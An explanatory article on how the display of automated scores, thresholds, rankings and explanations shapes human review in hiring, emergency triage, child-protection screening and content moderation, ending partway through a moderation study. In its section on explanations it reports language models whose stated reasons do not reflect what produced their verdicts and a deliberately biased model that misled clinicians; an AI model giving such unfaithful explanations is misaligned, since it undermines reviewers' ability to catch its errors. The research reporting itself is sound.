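# How the presentation of automated decisions shapes human oversight in hiring, triage and moderation

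## What stands between an automated decision and the people it concerns

An automated decision system is software that uses information about a person to decide, or help someone decide, what happens to them. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, hospitals to judge which patients need a doctor first, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. Some systems use machine learning to derive their rules from past cases, while others follow rules that people wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in its briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

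An automated decision system has a model and a presentation layer. The model turns an application, a set of vital signs or a post into a number or a category. The presentation layer is everything through which people encounter that output: the score on the screen, the explanation beside it, the input fields, the review thresholds, the notices and the appeal procedure. It determines who sees the output, in what form, and what they can do about it. Two employers can buy the same model and treat the same applicant differently, because one shows its recruiters every score and the other hides applicants who score below a threshold. The developer usually builds the screens, while the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions about people, usually sets the thresholds and writes the emails.

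Two groups of people encounter this layer. Reviewers, such as recruiters, triage nurses and content moderators, see the system's output and can accept, change or reject it. The persons affected are the applicants, patients and users the decisions concern. They rarely see the reviewer's screen, but they receive a message and sometimes a form for objecting. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system and neglecting the person affected.

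### One application with a score of 61

In an invented case, a company advertises for a logistics coordinator and receives 2,000 applications. Its software scores each one from 0 to 100 for fit with the job, and one application scores 61. The company has set the cut-off for review at 65. Applications that score 65 or higher appear on a recruiter's ranked list. The rest are further down the same list, behind a link marked "show all", and the system emails those applicants a rejection on Friday unless the recruiter intervenes. Anyone who gets the email may ask for a second look. The model and the score of 61 stay the same in everything that follows.

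The recruiter might never see that number. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed records from the hiring platform pymetrics, which computes a probability between 0 and 1 for each applicant. A cutoff of 0.5 separates "recommend" from "do not recommend". Some clients prefer to split the upper group in two, which can be shown as red, yellow and green, and others use five tiers. On a two-category display with a cutoff of 65, the invented application is marked "not recommended". With five equal bands, it falls in the second from the top, one point above that band's lower boundary. A display with a margin of error, such as 61 ± 6, would show the recruiter that the software cannot reliably distinguish this applicant from one who scored 65.

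*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, proposes a screen that recommends only when the evidence is good enough and the candidates are far enough apart. Otherwise, the screen shows a tie, prompts for a missing fact or defers. The review also suggests keeping hard requirements, such as a work permit or a location, visible outside the score. If an applicant forgot to fill in the work permit box, a line reading "work permit: not stated" might lead to a phone call, while a score of 61 alone would not.

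Putting information behind a link can have the same effect as leaving it out. *Better Together* (2025) describes an AI interviewing tool whose report contains a rating for each skill, a composite score from 0 to 100 and a link to the video and full transcript. Recruiters typically don't open the link.

The company chose the cut-off of 65, perhaps only because its recruiter can read no more than about 300 applications. Positions on pymetrics drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. An escalation threshold is the score or confidence level at which a case goes to a person instead of being decided automatically. If the company lowered its threshold to 60, the recruiter would see the application. It could also keep the cut-off at 65 and have a person review every application scoring between 55 and 65,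 as too close to the cut-off to decide automatically, or review a random sample of those below it. The EDPS warns that sampling tends to catch mistakes only after the decision has taken effect and does not help people outside the sample.

If the recruiter does click "show all", the application appears in 412th place, and a rank shows even less than a score about how close the candidates are. Other tools work differently. At Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency that *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines, recruiters first see a slate of recommended candidates and then run their own searches and filters, and they need not pick anyone from the slate. With such a tool, a search for "customs paperwork" could bring up the applicant whatever the score. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) presents a prototype with a toggle that ranks candidates in a way that allows for uncertainty and adds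 a second table of people for whom the model's predictions are least certain, so recruiters see different names. In the EDPS's view, even the colours on a display can hurry a reviewer into accepting a decision.

If the recruiter thinks the software is wrong, she can override it by making a decision that differs from its recommendation. This may take one click, or it may require a manager's signature and a paragraph in a reason field, the box or menu where a reviewer records why she made her decision. Agreeing is quicker than overriding if the company requires reasons only for overrides, but not if it requires them for every decision.

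The applicant's rejection email might say only that the company has chosen other candidates. He would not learn that software scored him or that he fell four points short. A fuller notice of reasons, the message that tells the person affected what was decided and why, could add that the system found no experience with customs paperwork. He could then dispute that finding, because he did that work for three years under a different job title.

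The company also chooses how the second review works. It can send the request back to the same recruiter, with the score of 61 and the word "rejected" at the top of the screen, or to a colleague who reads the application without seeing either. It can let the applicant add the missing experience or limit the review to the original file. A link in the email will probably draw more requests than a postal address.

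### The same parts in triage and moderation

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency, and in an emergency department a nurse does it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses data from the patient's arrival to estimate the probabilities that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. Thresholds convert these probabilities into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with an explanation in ordinary language, and can assign a different level.

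Hospital software monitors for patients whose condition may soon worsen, and its output has to reach staff who are busy with something else. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists five ways to deliver it: a pop-up that blocks the screen until the clinician responds, a passive score on a dashboard, a worklist of high-risk patients, a link to a set of suggested orders, and a message to a team. The hospital's choice of threshold also matters, because one model can support different clinical strategies at different thresholds, according to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

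Staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. A screening tool scores each report from 1 to 20 and shows staff the result in one of three forms. Under the county's rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), staff see the words "high-risk protocol" if the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household. They see "low-risk protocol" if the score is 1 to 12 and there is no child under seven. In all other cases they see the number. The high-risk protocol also preselects the decision to investigate, and the low-risk protocol the decision to dismiss, but supervisors can override either. The investigator who takes the case never sees the score.

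Even the county's descriptions of that score vary. Its 2024 paper defines the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes it as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. These are different events because much harm never comes before a judge. A screener who knows only the second description could take a 17 as a measure of the likelihood of any harm, which the model does not estimate.

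In content moderation, a typical model estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform may automatically remove posts that score above a threshold and send doubtful ones to a moderator. According to the European Commission, platforms in the EU must then give the user a statement with clear and specific reasons, including the law or term of service behind the decision. The user may then appeal.

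The settings differ widely in volume. Allegheny's hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day. Emergency departments in the United States receive more than 145 million visits a year, about 400,000 a day. Online platforms submitted some 3.8 billion statements of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* over six months, or roughly 21 million a day, too many for any workforce to review the decisions beforehand. Of those decisions, 43% were fully automated.

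This leaves less time for each case. The EDPS notes that moderators must often judge a flagged item within seconds. A triage nurse has three to five minutes to weigh the complaint, the vital signs and the medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Recruiters seldom face such short time limits, but those at Jobindex look at about 106 CVs per job.

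The harm an error does depends on the setting. In triage, underestimating a patient's urgency can kill them within the hour, while overestimating it takes a bed from someone else. A child-protection hotline that misjudges a call can leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary investigation. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, though perhaps too late to matter, and a harmful post it missed may already have reached thousands of people. In hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance at a job, and the employer usually never learns of the mistake because it does not see how the people it rejected would have worked.

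### Approving, monitoring and going along

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce the risk of harm. By that definition, a recruiter who happens to notice an odd score is an overseer only if someone has given her the task and trained her for it. In a hiring example from the paper, the hiring manager also has a tool that warns of poor audio in a recorded interview, because a bad transcript can lower the fit score.

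*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles for people who review automated decisions, based on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If the process stops, the reviewer is "in the loop", and no decision takes effect without her. If the process continues, she is "on the loop". She monitors the system and can step in, but it does not need her to act to produce a result.

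The recruiter in the example is both a gate and a switch. She is a gate for applicants who score above 65, because none of them gets an interview until she clicks "invite". For those below 65 she is at most a switch, because the rejections go out on Friday whether or not she has looked. If the company made the rejections wait for her click, she would also become a gate for the application scored 61. That might help the applicant very little, because she could approve 1,700 rejections in one batch. Baum and Laux do not count such rubber-stamping as oversight. They reserve the word for someone in the switch position who has the preparation and the real ability to intervene. The EDPS uses it more loosely, for anyone who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. Legal tests of human review similarly depend on whether the person's involvement is more than a formality.

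Some oversight takes place apart from individual cases. A personnel manager who studies the scores each month and asks the developer for a correction does not help the applicant whose rejection has already gone out, but may help the next one. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight. They also describe an anticipatory mode, in which someone sets limits in advance and revises them in light of the results. A quarterly review of the limit of 65 would be an example.

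Overseers in any position need certain conditions to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise when to do so, control over their own conduct (which requires not being exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. An interface can provide the first two more easily than the others.

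Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. A recruiter shows this bias if she sees "not recommended", skims the application and moves on. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even with a person at the end of the process.

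Anchoring, an older idea from psychology, is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first number they see. It can affect even reviewers who don't trust the software. Suppose the recruiter would have given the application 72 without seeing the software's score. Having seen the 61, she reads carefully, decides the software was too harsh, and settles on 64, which still misses the cut-off. If the screen had asked for her rating before showing the score, the 61 could not have influenced it. Measuring how strongly displayed scores sway real reviewers takes experiments, because a company's own records seldom show how a reviewer reached a rejection. The log entry can be the same whether she read carefully, glanced at the application, or was swayed by the score.

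## How a displayed score or ranking changes a reviewer's judgement

Researchers can measure the effect of a score by changing the display while keeping the application the same. Results so far are mixed. In one experiment, people choosing among CVs reproduced the racial bias of a simulated AI almost exactly. In another, admissions officers at an American university made much the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw. Part of the explanation is that each step between the model and the display removes some information the reviewer could have used.

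### From a probability to a shortlist

Many models start by estimating a probability. The logistics applicant's score of 61 might come from an estimated 0.31 chance that a recruiter would invite him. If the developer had trained the model on slightly different past cases, the estimate might have been 0.27 or 0.36, but the screen shows only one number. It also seldom shows what event the model predicts. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a university whose models estimate an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. A high score there means that the applicant resembles people the university admitted in the past, not that they would do well in its courses.

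Raw probabilities are hard to read when most of them are small, so developers convert them. The university sorts its applicants into tenths and shows officers a number from 1 to 10. Since it admits only about 5% of applicants, those with a 4 and a 6 may have almost the same slim chance of admission, while those with a 9 and a 10 may have very different chances, even though each step looks equal on the screen.

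The first version of Allegheny County's child-protection score reduced several predictions to one number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two models, one estimating the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and the other the chance of another call about the child. The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20 by dividing cases into twenty equal groups. An 18 meant that the estimate was higher than for roughly 85% of the cases used to build the scale, not that the risk was 18 in 20. The software then displayed only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report, so a call about three children produced six scores, but the screener saw one. She could not tell from it which child or outcome it referred to, and a large family had more chances of a high score than a small one.

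Bands and colours discard more information than a numerical score. On a two-category display with a cut-off of 65, an applicant who scored 64 looks the same as one who scored 12 but the opposite of one who scored 65.

Another defect of a ranked list is that it gives everyone a separate place. Suppose 40 applicants score between 60 and 62, too close together for the model to distinguish reliably. One still appears 395th and another 434th. The software has to break ties somehow, perhaps by date of application, and the recruiter has no way of knowing that it did.

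The last step is the shortlist, which leaves some candidates out altogether. The recommender at Jobindex picks 100 candidates for each job from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, that roughly matches the number of CVs recruiters looked at per job before the system existed. This is a sensible way to set the list's length, but it isn't based on any difference in quality between the 100th and 101st candidates. A recruiter can find the 101st only by searching.

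### The same CV with a different score

A reviewer who sees a score of 61 will probably assume the same application would score 61 again tomorrow. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, gives reason to doubt that assumption. The campaign group tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It set up ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten invented candidates with the same CV, and had each candidate apply for one of the jobs. Then it had all ten candidates apply to a single advertisement, and repeated the exercise for a legal officer job.

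Identical CVs got different scores on both platforms. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Privacy International also asked ChatGPT to write CVs using the language of the job descriptions. These scored higher than CVs written by people, even though they named no specific employers or universities, which a recruiter would notice at once. The platforms explained little or nothing about how they calculated scores. Both used algorithmic assessment by default, so recruiters would work with scores unless they changed the settings.

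The test covered two products and two kinds of job, and Manatal had labelled its AI features as beta. Privacy International examined the scores and not the recruiters who use them, so its findings cannot establish how many real applicants lost an interview this way. The findings show that a single score can be a poor guide to what the software would produce if someone ran it again. A developer could run the scoring ten times and display the spread as a margin of error.

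Scores can also change because the model behind them changes. Lee and colleagues built two admissions models with the same method and the same kinds of information, but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. Although the models were about equally accurate overall, they put 73% of applicants in different tenths, with an average difference of about one and a half steps across the whole pool. They disagreed most in the middle of the scale and least about the strongest and weakest applicants. An institution that retrains its model every year will move many applicants up or down, and a reviewer can't tell from one applicant's score that this has happened.

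### People who followed the recommendation

Much of the early evidence came from courts or from experiments that simulated court decisions. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict whether defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants. The participants were not judges and could not send anyone to jail, but the experiments helped shift attention from the accuracy of models to how people use them.

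In hiring, the most striking results come from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 528 online participants in the United States a job description and five CVs, with four minutes to choose three people for interview. Four of the candidates were men whose work histories other participants had rated as about equally good. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and participants could infer this from their names and their memberships of student and community groups. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant had picked two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often white candidates were in the majority.

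For well-paid jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, participants who saw no recommendations chose a white majority 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended both white candidates and neither of the others, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. The often-repeated finding that people follow biased AI up to 90% of the time refers to these deliberately extreme cases, and it measures how often the recommended group had the majority, not how often people accepted individual recommendations.

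The milder cases of bias matter more in practice. Wilson and colleagues measured how three real language models ranked CVs and gave their simulated AI the same bias, which for well-paid jobs favoured white candidates about 74% of the time. Participants then chose mostly white candidates 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, participants' choices reversed too. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose the two groups at similar rates, so the AI was not reinforcing a prejudice they already had.

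Having a low opinion of the AI's recommendations did little to stop participants from following them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor still chose a white majority about 45 percentage points less often. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task appeared to shift choices about 13 percentage points away from the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

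Following the AI in this experiment may have seemed more reasonable to participants than it looks. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI's advice did not mean choosing a weaker candidate, and no fact in the CVs could contradict the recommendations. An earlier study, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), used a task with right answers. Online workers read eight short biographies and tried to find the four people in a given occupation, such as the surgeons among the physicians. Working alone, they found between 52% and 61%, depending on the occupation, and they did about as well with randomly chosen recommendations. With recommendations from either of two good models, they found between 61% and 75%, although each model found at least 78% by itself. They also gained more from a simple word-counting model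 than from a neural network of similar accuracy, even though the screen was identical, so the format of a display is evidently not the only thing that affects how far people follow recommendations.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI. Some used a generic system that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, although their own preferences still affected the outcome. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and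 the research team concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI. The choices were hypothetical, and the equal rates show only that participants were no more suspicious of discriminatory advice than of fair advice, not that they accepted either blindly.

Recruiters may not notice the influence. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who use generative AI, mostly about work done before any candidate is scored. The recruiters believed that they had the final say, but they also used AI to define job qualifications, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who makes up her own mind from a summary still hasn't seen what the software left out. Her assurance that she decides for herself is therefore weak evidence that she does. Interviews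 with 22 people cannot measure how often this use of AI changes a decision, and the study included only people who already used these tools.

### Admissions officers and Danish recruiters

Some professionals in field studies were much harder to sway. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges in Virginia responded to a sentencing score by giving longer terms to people who scored higher, but they were lenient with young defendants despite high scores and used the tool less over time. In Kentucky, where a reform used risk scores to set a recommended default for bail, judges used their discretion to impose harsher conditions than the default more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

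The admissions study is the most direct test of whether a particular score matters. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of their two equally defensible models would supply the score shown to officers. They used this design because it would have been unethical to give applicants scores they knew to be too low. The officers did not know which model had produced the score. The models disagreed on 14,305 applicants, and for these applicants chance alone determined whether officers saw the more or less favourable score.

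Showing the higher score made almost no difference. The officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants who appeared with the higher score and 4.0% of those who appeared with the lower, a gap well within the range of chance. They did not respond more consistently when the two scores were further apart. Across all applications, admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but the experiment suggests this was because the models predicted fairly well what the officers would have decided anyway. An auditor who saw only those rates might have concluded that officers were obeying the software.

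Lee and colleagues acknowledge the result's limits. Their data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point, but on a base admission rate of 4%, one point would mean a quarter more admissions, so a modest influence remains possible. Because every application carried a score, the study cannot show whether officers would have chosen differently without one. It also does not distinguish officers who paid little attention to the score from officers who took it seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The officers had plenty of other information, including essays and letters of recommendation. The university presented the score as a rough signal of which files to read first and never used it as a cut-off.

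At Jobindex, a list of recommended candidates seemed to bring recruiters somewhat closer to contacting women and men at equal rates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, including many for which recruiters skipped the list and searched by hand. The study divides the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so 1 means parity and a lower value means recruiters were less likely to contact women.

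| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if Jobindex had contacted the top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiter alone, after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter choosing from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter searching by hand after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| Recruiter's whole selection after looking at the list | 0.85 |

When recruiters chose from the software's list, their choices were closer to gender parity than the list itself, and their own later searches came closest. The screens hid names, photographs and gender, so recruiters were not simply spotting women and adding them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* suggests that careful attention produces fairer choices, because the ratio rose from the candidates recruiters glanced at to those they opened, and again to those they contacted. It also suggests that the list may have influenced the later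 searches.

The list itself may have had no effect. Recruiters decided job by job whether to look at it, partly according to how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. If they skipped it for jobs in which women are harder to find, the same pattern would appear. The software's own recommendations were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters looked than for all jobs together (0.71 against 0.70), so the two sets of jobs differed from the start. That difference is small compared with the gap between 0.81 and 0.85, but the jobs may also have differed in ways the data don't show. The measure also compares all women and men with CVs online, whether or not they were qualified for the job, and software inferred many people's gender from their first names. One of the two researchers works at Jobindex. Only a trial that assigned the list to jobs at random could show whether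 looking at it helps.

### When the hotline's scores were wrong

Unlike in these field studies, many of the scores displayed at the Allegheny hotline are known to have been wrong. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros instead of facts about a family, including its earlier contact with child welfare services. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off, and the staff did not know. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff saw and the action they took, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

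The staff had been paying attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also noticed when a score was too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported their judgement. After investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the cases the software had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

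Staff did not correct for scores that were too high in the same way. Those scores made little difference to what staff did, except at the top of the scale, where the software labelled a report "mandatory screen-in" and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with that label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, although some families in the mislabelled reports may have warranted a visit for other reasons.

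De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they offer plausible explanations. The staff heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the facts that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced, so they knew how to read those records. The screen showed no reasons for the score, and a tidy summary of the wrong inputs might have discouraged them from checking. Throughout, a "correct" score means the one the model would have produced with the right inputs, which could still be wrong about the child.

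According to Allegheny County (2019), the first version of the tool ran until November 2018. After an independent evaluation, the county introduced a second version in December with a new algorithm, other data sources and different rules for staff. In 2022 the Associated Press (AP) questioned the tool's effect on racial disparities, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services disputed several of the AP's points.

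Later studies of race make different comparisons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compare the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to Lee and colleagues, the staff cut the gap between the rates at which Black and white children faced investigation from 20% to 9%. Rittenhouse (2026) compares decisions made with and without the tool, and finds that introducing it reduced disparities in both investigations and removals from home. These findings are compatible, because a tool can reduce disparities compared with what staff did before and still produce larger ones when it decides alone than when staff are involved.

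The tool is still in use, but its screen now shows protocol labels and preselected decisions, unlike the version De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. The staff who caught the 2016 and 2017 errors saw a number they could question. We can't assume that their successors, many of whom may never have done the job without the tool, would catch the same errors when they see a label instead.

### Where a display sways people and where it does not

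None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so any explanation of why their results differ is partly guesswork. Professional experience does not fully explain the differences, because the human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

Reviewers' access to other evidence explains more. Hotline staff had the call and the records, admissions officers had the essays, and Peng and colleagues' participants had biographies that contained real clues. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four equally good CVs and about a minute for each. When nothing in the file separates two people, a label beside one name is enough to settle the choice. A recruiter with 300 applications will meet many such pairs, particularly near the cut-off.

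The size and meaning of the displayed difference probably also matter. Changing "not recommended" to "recommended" reverses the software's advice, whereas changing a 6 to an 8 on a scale that officers use to plan their reading does not advise them to do anything. The admissions study might have had different results if the university had turned the same scores into red and green labels, or rejected everyone below a 5.

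Whether a reviewer catches an error may depend most on the kind of error. A hotline worker who sees a low score and a file full of earlier investigations can tell from that one case that something is wrong. Racial or gender bias is rarely visible in a single case. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, each recommendation for a white candidate was defensible because he was as qualified as the others, and the bias became visible only when the researchers counted hundreds of choices. A recruiter who reads applications carefully, one at a time, can catch a missing job or a misread date, but someone has to look at the totals to catch a bias.

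## Whether an explanation beside the recommendation helps reviewers catch errors

In most experiments, explanations have made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Developers add explanations to give reviewers something smaller to check. To check a score of 61, a recruiter would have to redo most of the calculation behind it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review from the research lab of the French data protection authority, makes this point about numerical outputs in general. A line reading "no experience with customs paperwork" is meant to be easier to check, so that she notices if the reason is wrong and rejects the recommendation.

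### Where the reasons come from

If software scores a CV by adding up a weight for each word, highlighting the words with the largest weights shows exactly which ones contributed most to the score. A neural network doesn't calculate its output as a simple sum of word weights, so developers often use a method called LIME, which deletes words from the text, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to those changes. The resulting highlights approximate how the network treats that one text. Heatmaps similarly colour the regions of an image that most affected the output. They show which part of an X-ray mattered, but not what the model identified there.

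A list of factors might read "customs experience −9, years in logistics +6". One common method, SHAP, divides the difference between this applicant's score and the average score among the facts in the file. The figures describe, usually approximately, how the model used those facts. A deduction for a gap in employment therefore shows that the gap lowered the score, not that it makes someone a worse coordinator.

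Software can also show similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with comparable histories and what happened to them. If the software finds these cases only after scoring the applicant, they may not have affected the score. Other methods estimate which training cases most influenced the score, which comes closer to explaining how the software reached it.

A confidence figure estimates how often recommendations like this one are right, without giving reasons. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the recommendations marked "80%" are correct. Neural networks often produce poorly calibrated figures, which developers can correct by comparing them with actual results on cases they have set aside. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the chance that a language model's moderation decision is wrong, based on that language model's output.

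Explanations written by a language model are the hardest to interpret, because the text may not describe what produced the verdict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o made a prediction and defended it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prediction stayed the same across all three styles in 56 of 58 cases in one dataset and 55 of 58 in the other, so more forceful wording did not mean a more reliable prediction. Some systems ask the model to reason before answering, but the reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. Barot cites a study by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which a model often chose the correct diagnosis after misreading the medical image.

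The reasons language models give for hiring recommendations have a similar problem. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) reports that when nine models wrote pros, cons and a recommendation for each candidate, two of them strongly recommended everyone. The pros and cons those two listed therefore did not lead to different recommendations for different candidates. Finding out what does affect a model's recommendation takes an experiment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) adapts a method that labour economists use to study human recruiters, putting the model in the recruiter's place. The results describe how the model behaves across many applications, which helps a developer more than a recruiter reviewing one CV.

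### How accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors

A useful explanation makes reviewers accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones. Average accuracy combines these two effects. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations about applicants and 80 are right, and a recruiter decides each case with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
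|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 78 |

The reviewer's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but the share of errors she catches falls from 50% to 30%. She would have reached 80% accuracy by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of those that a reviewer accepts, and *c* the share of wrong ones she rejects, her accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. A gain of one percentage point in *a* offsets a loss of four points in *c* when *p* is 0.8, and a loss of nineteen when *p* is 0.95. Average accuracy therefore becomes a poorer measure of whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes as the software gets more accurate.

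Several favourable results look like weak evidence that explanations help reviewers catch errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy and found that the software alone was even more accurate. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the software 87%, and people with its help 75%. Those participants could have improved simply by agreeing with the software more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so its participants had no errors to catch.

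### Reviews, X-rays and hate speech

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions), so that each could correct the other.

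Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation with a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right on their own, 89% with the recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's errors there without help.

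Participants with limited time could use the confidence figures to choose which cases to check first. For both kinds of review, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half of the cases where it was less confident. Even good figures give no warning of errors the AI makes confidently, such as the eighth. Every recommendation came with a figure, so the experiment can't show how much the figures helped. In earlier work (2024), however, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with a prediction alone. When Bansal and colleagues added the case for the opposite answer to the AI's less confident recommendations, participants still had to work out the right answer for themselves. They agreed with the AI less often but were no more accurate overall.

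In a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Each saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model, and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that pointed to irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

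| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% they got right without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points the clinicians had lost, and that difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a full recovery. The clinicians answered a web survey, and most were not specialists in reading X-rays. Specialists may not gain much from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. When a heatmap was added, their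 accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Content moderators usually know the rules by heart, so an explanation may save them time without changing their decisions. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the offending words. In the post "immigrants are parasites", for example, one tag marks "immigrants" as the target and another marks "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

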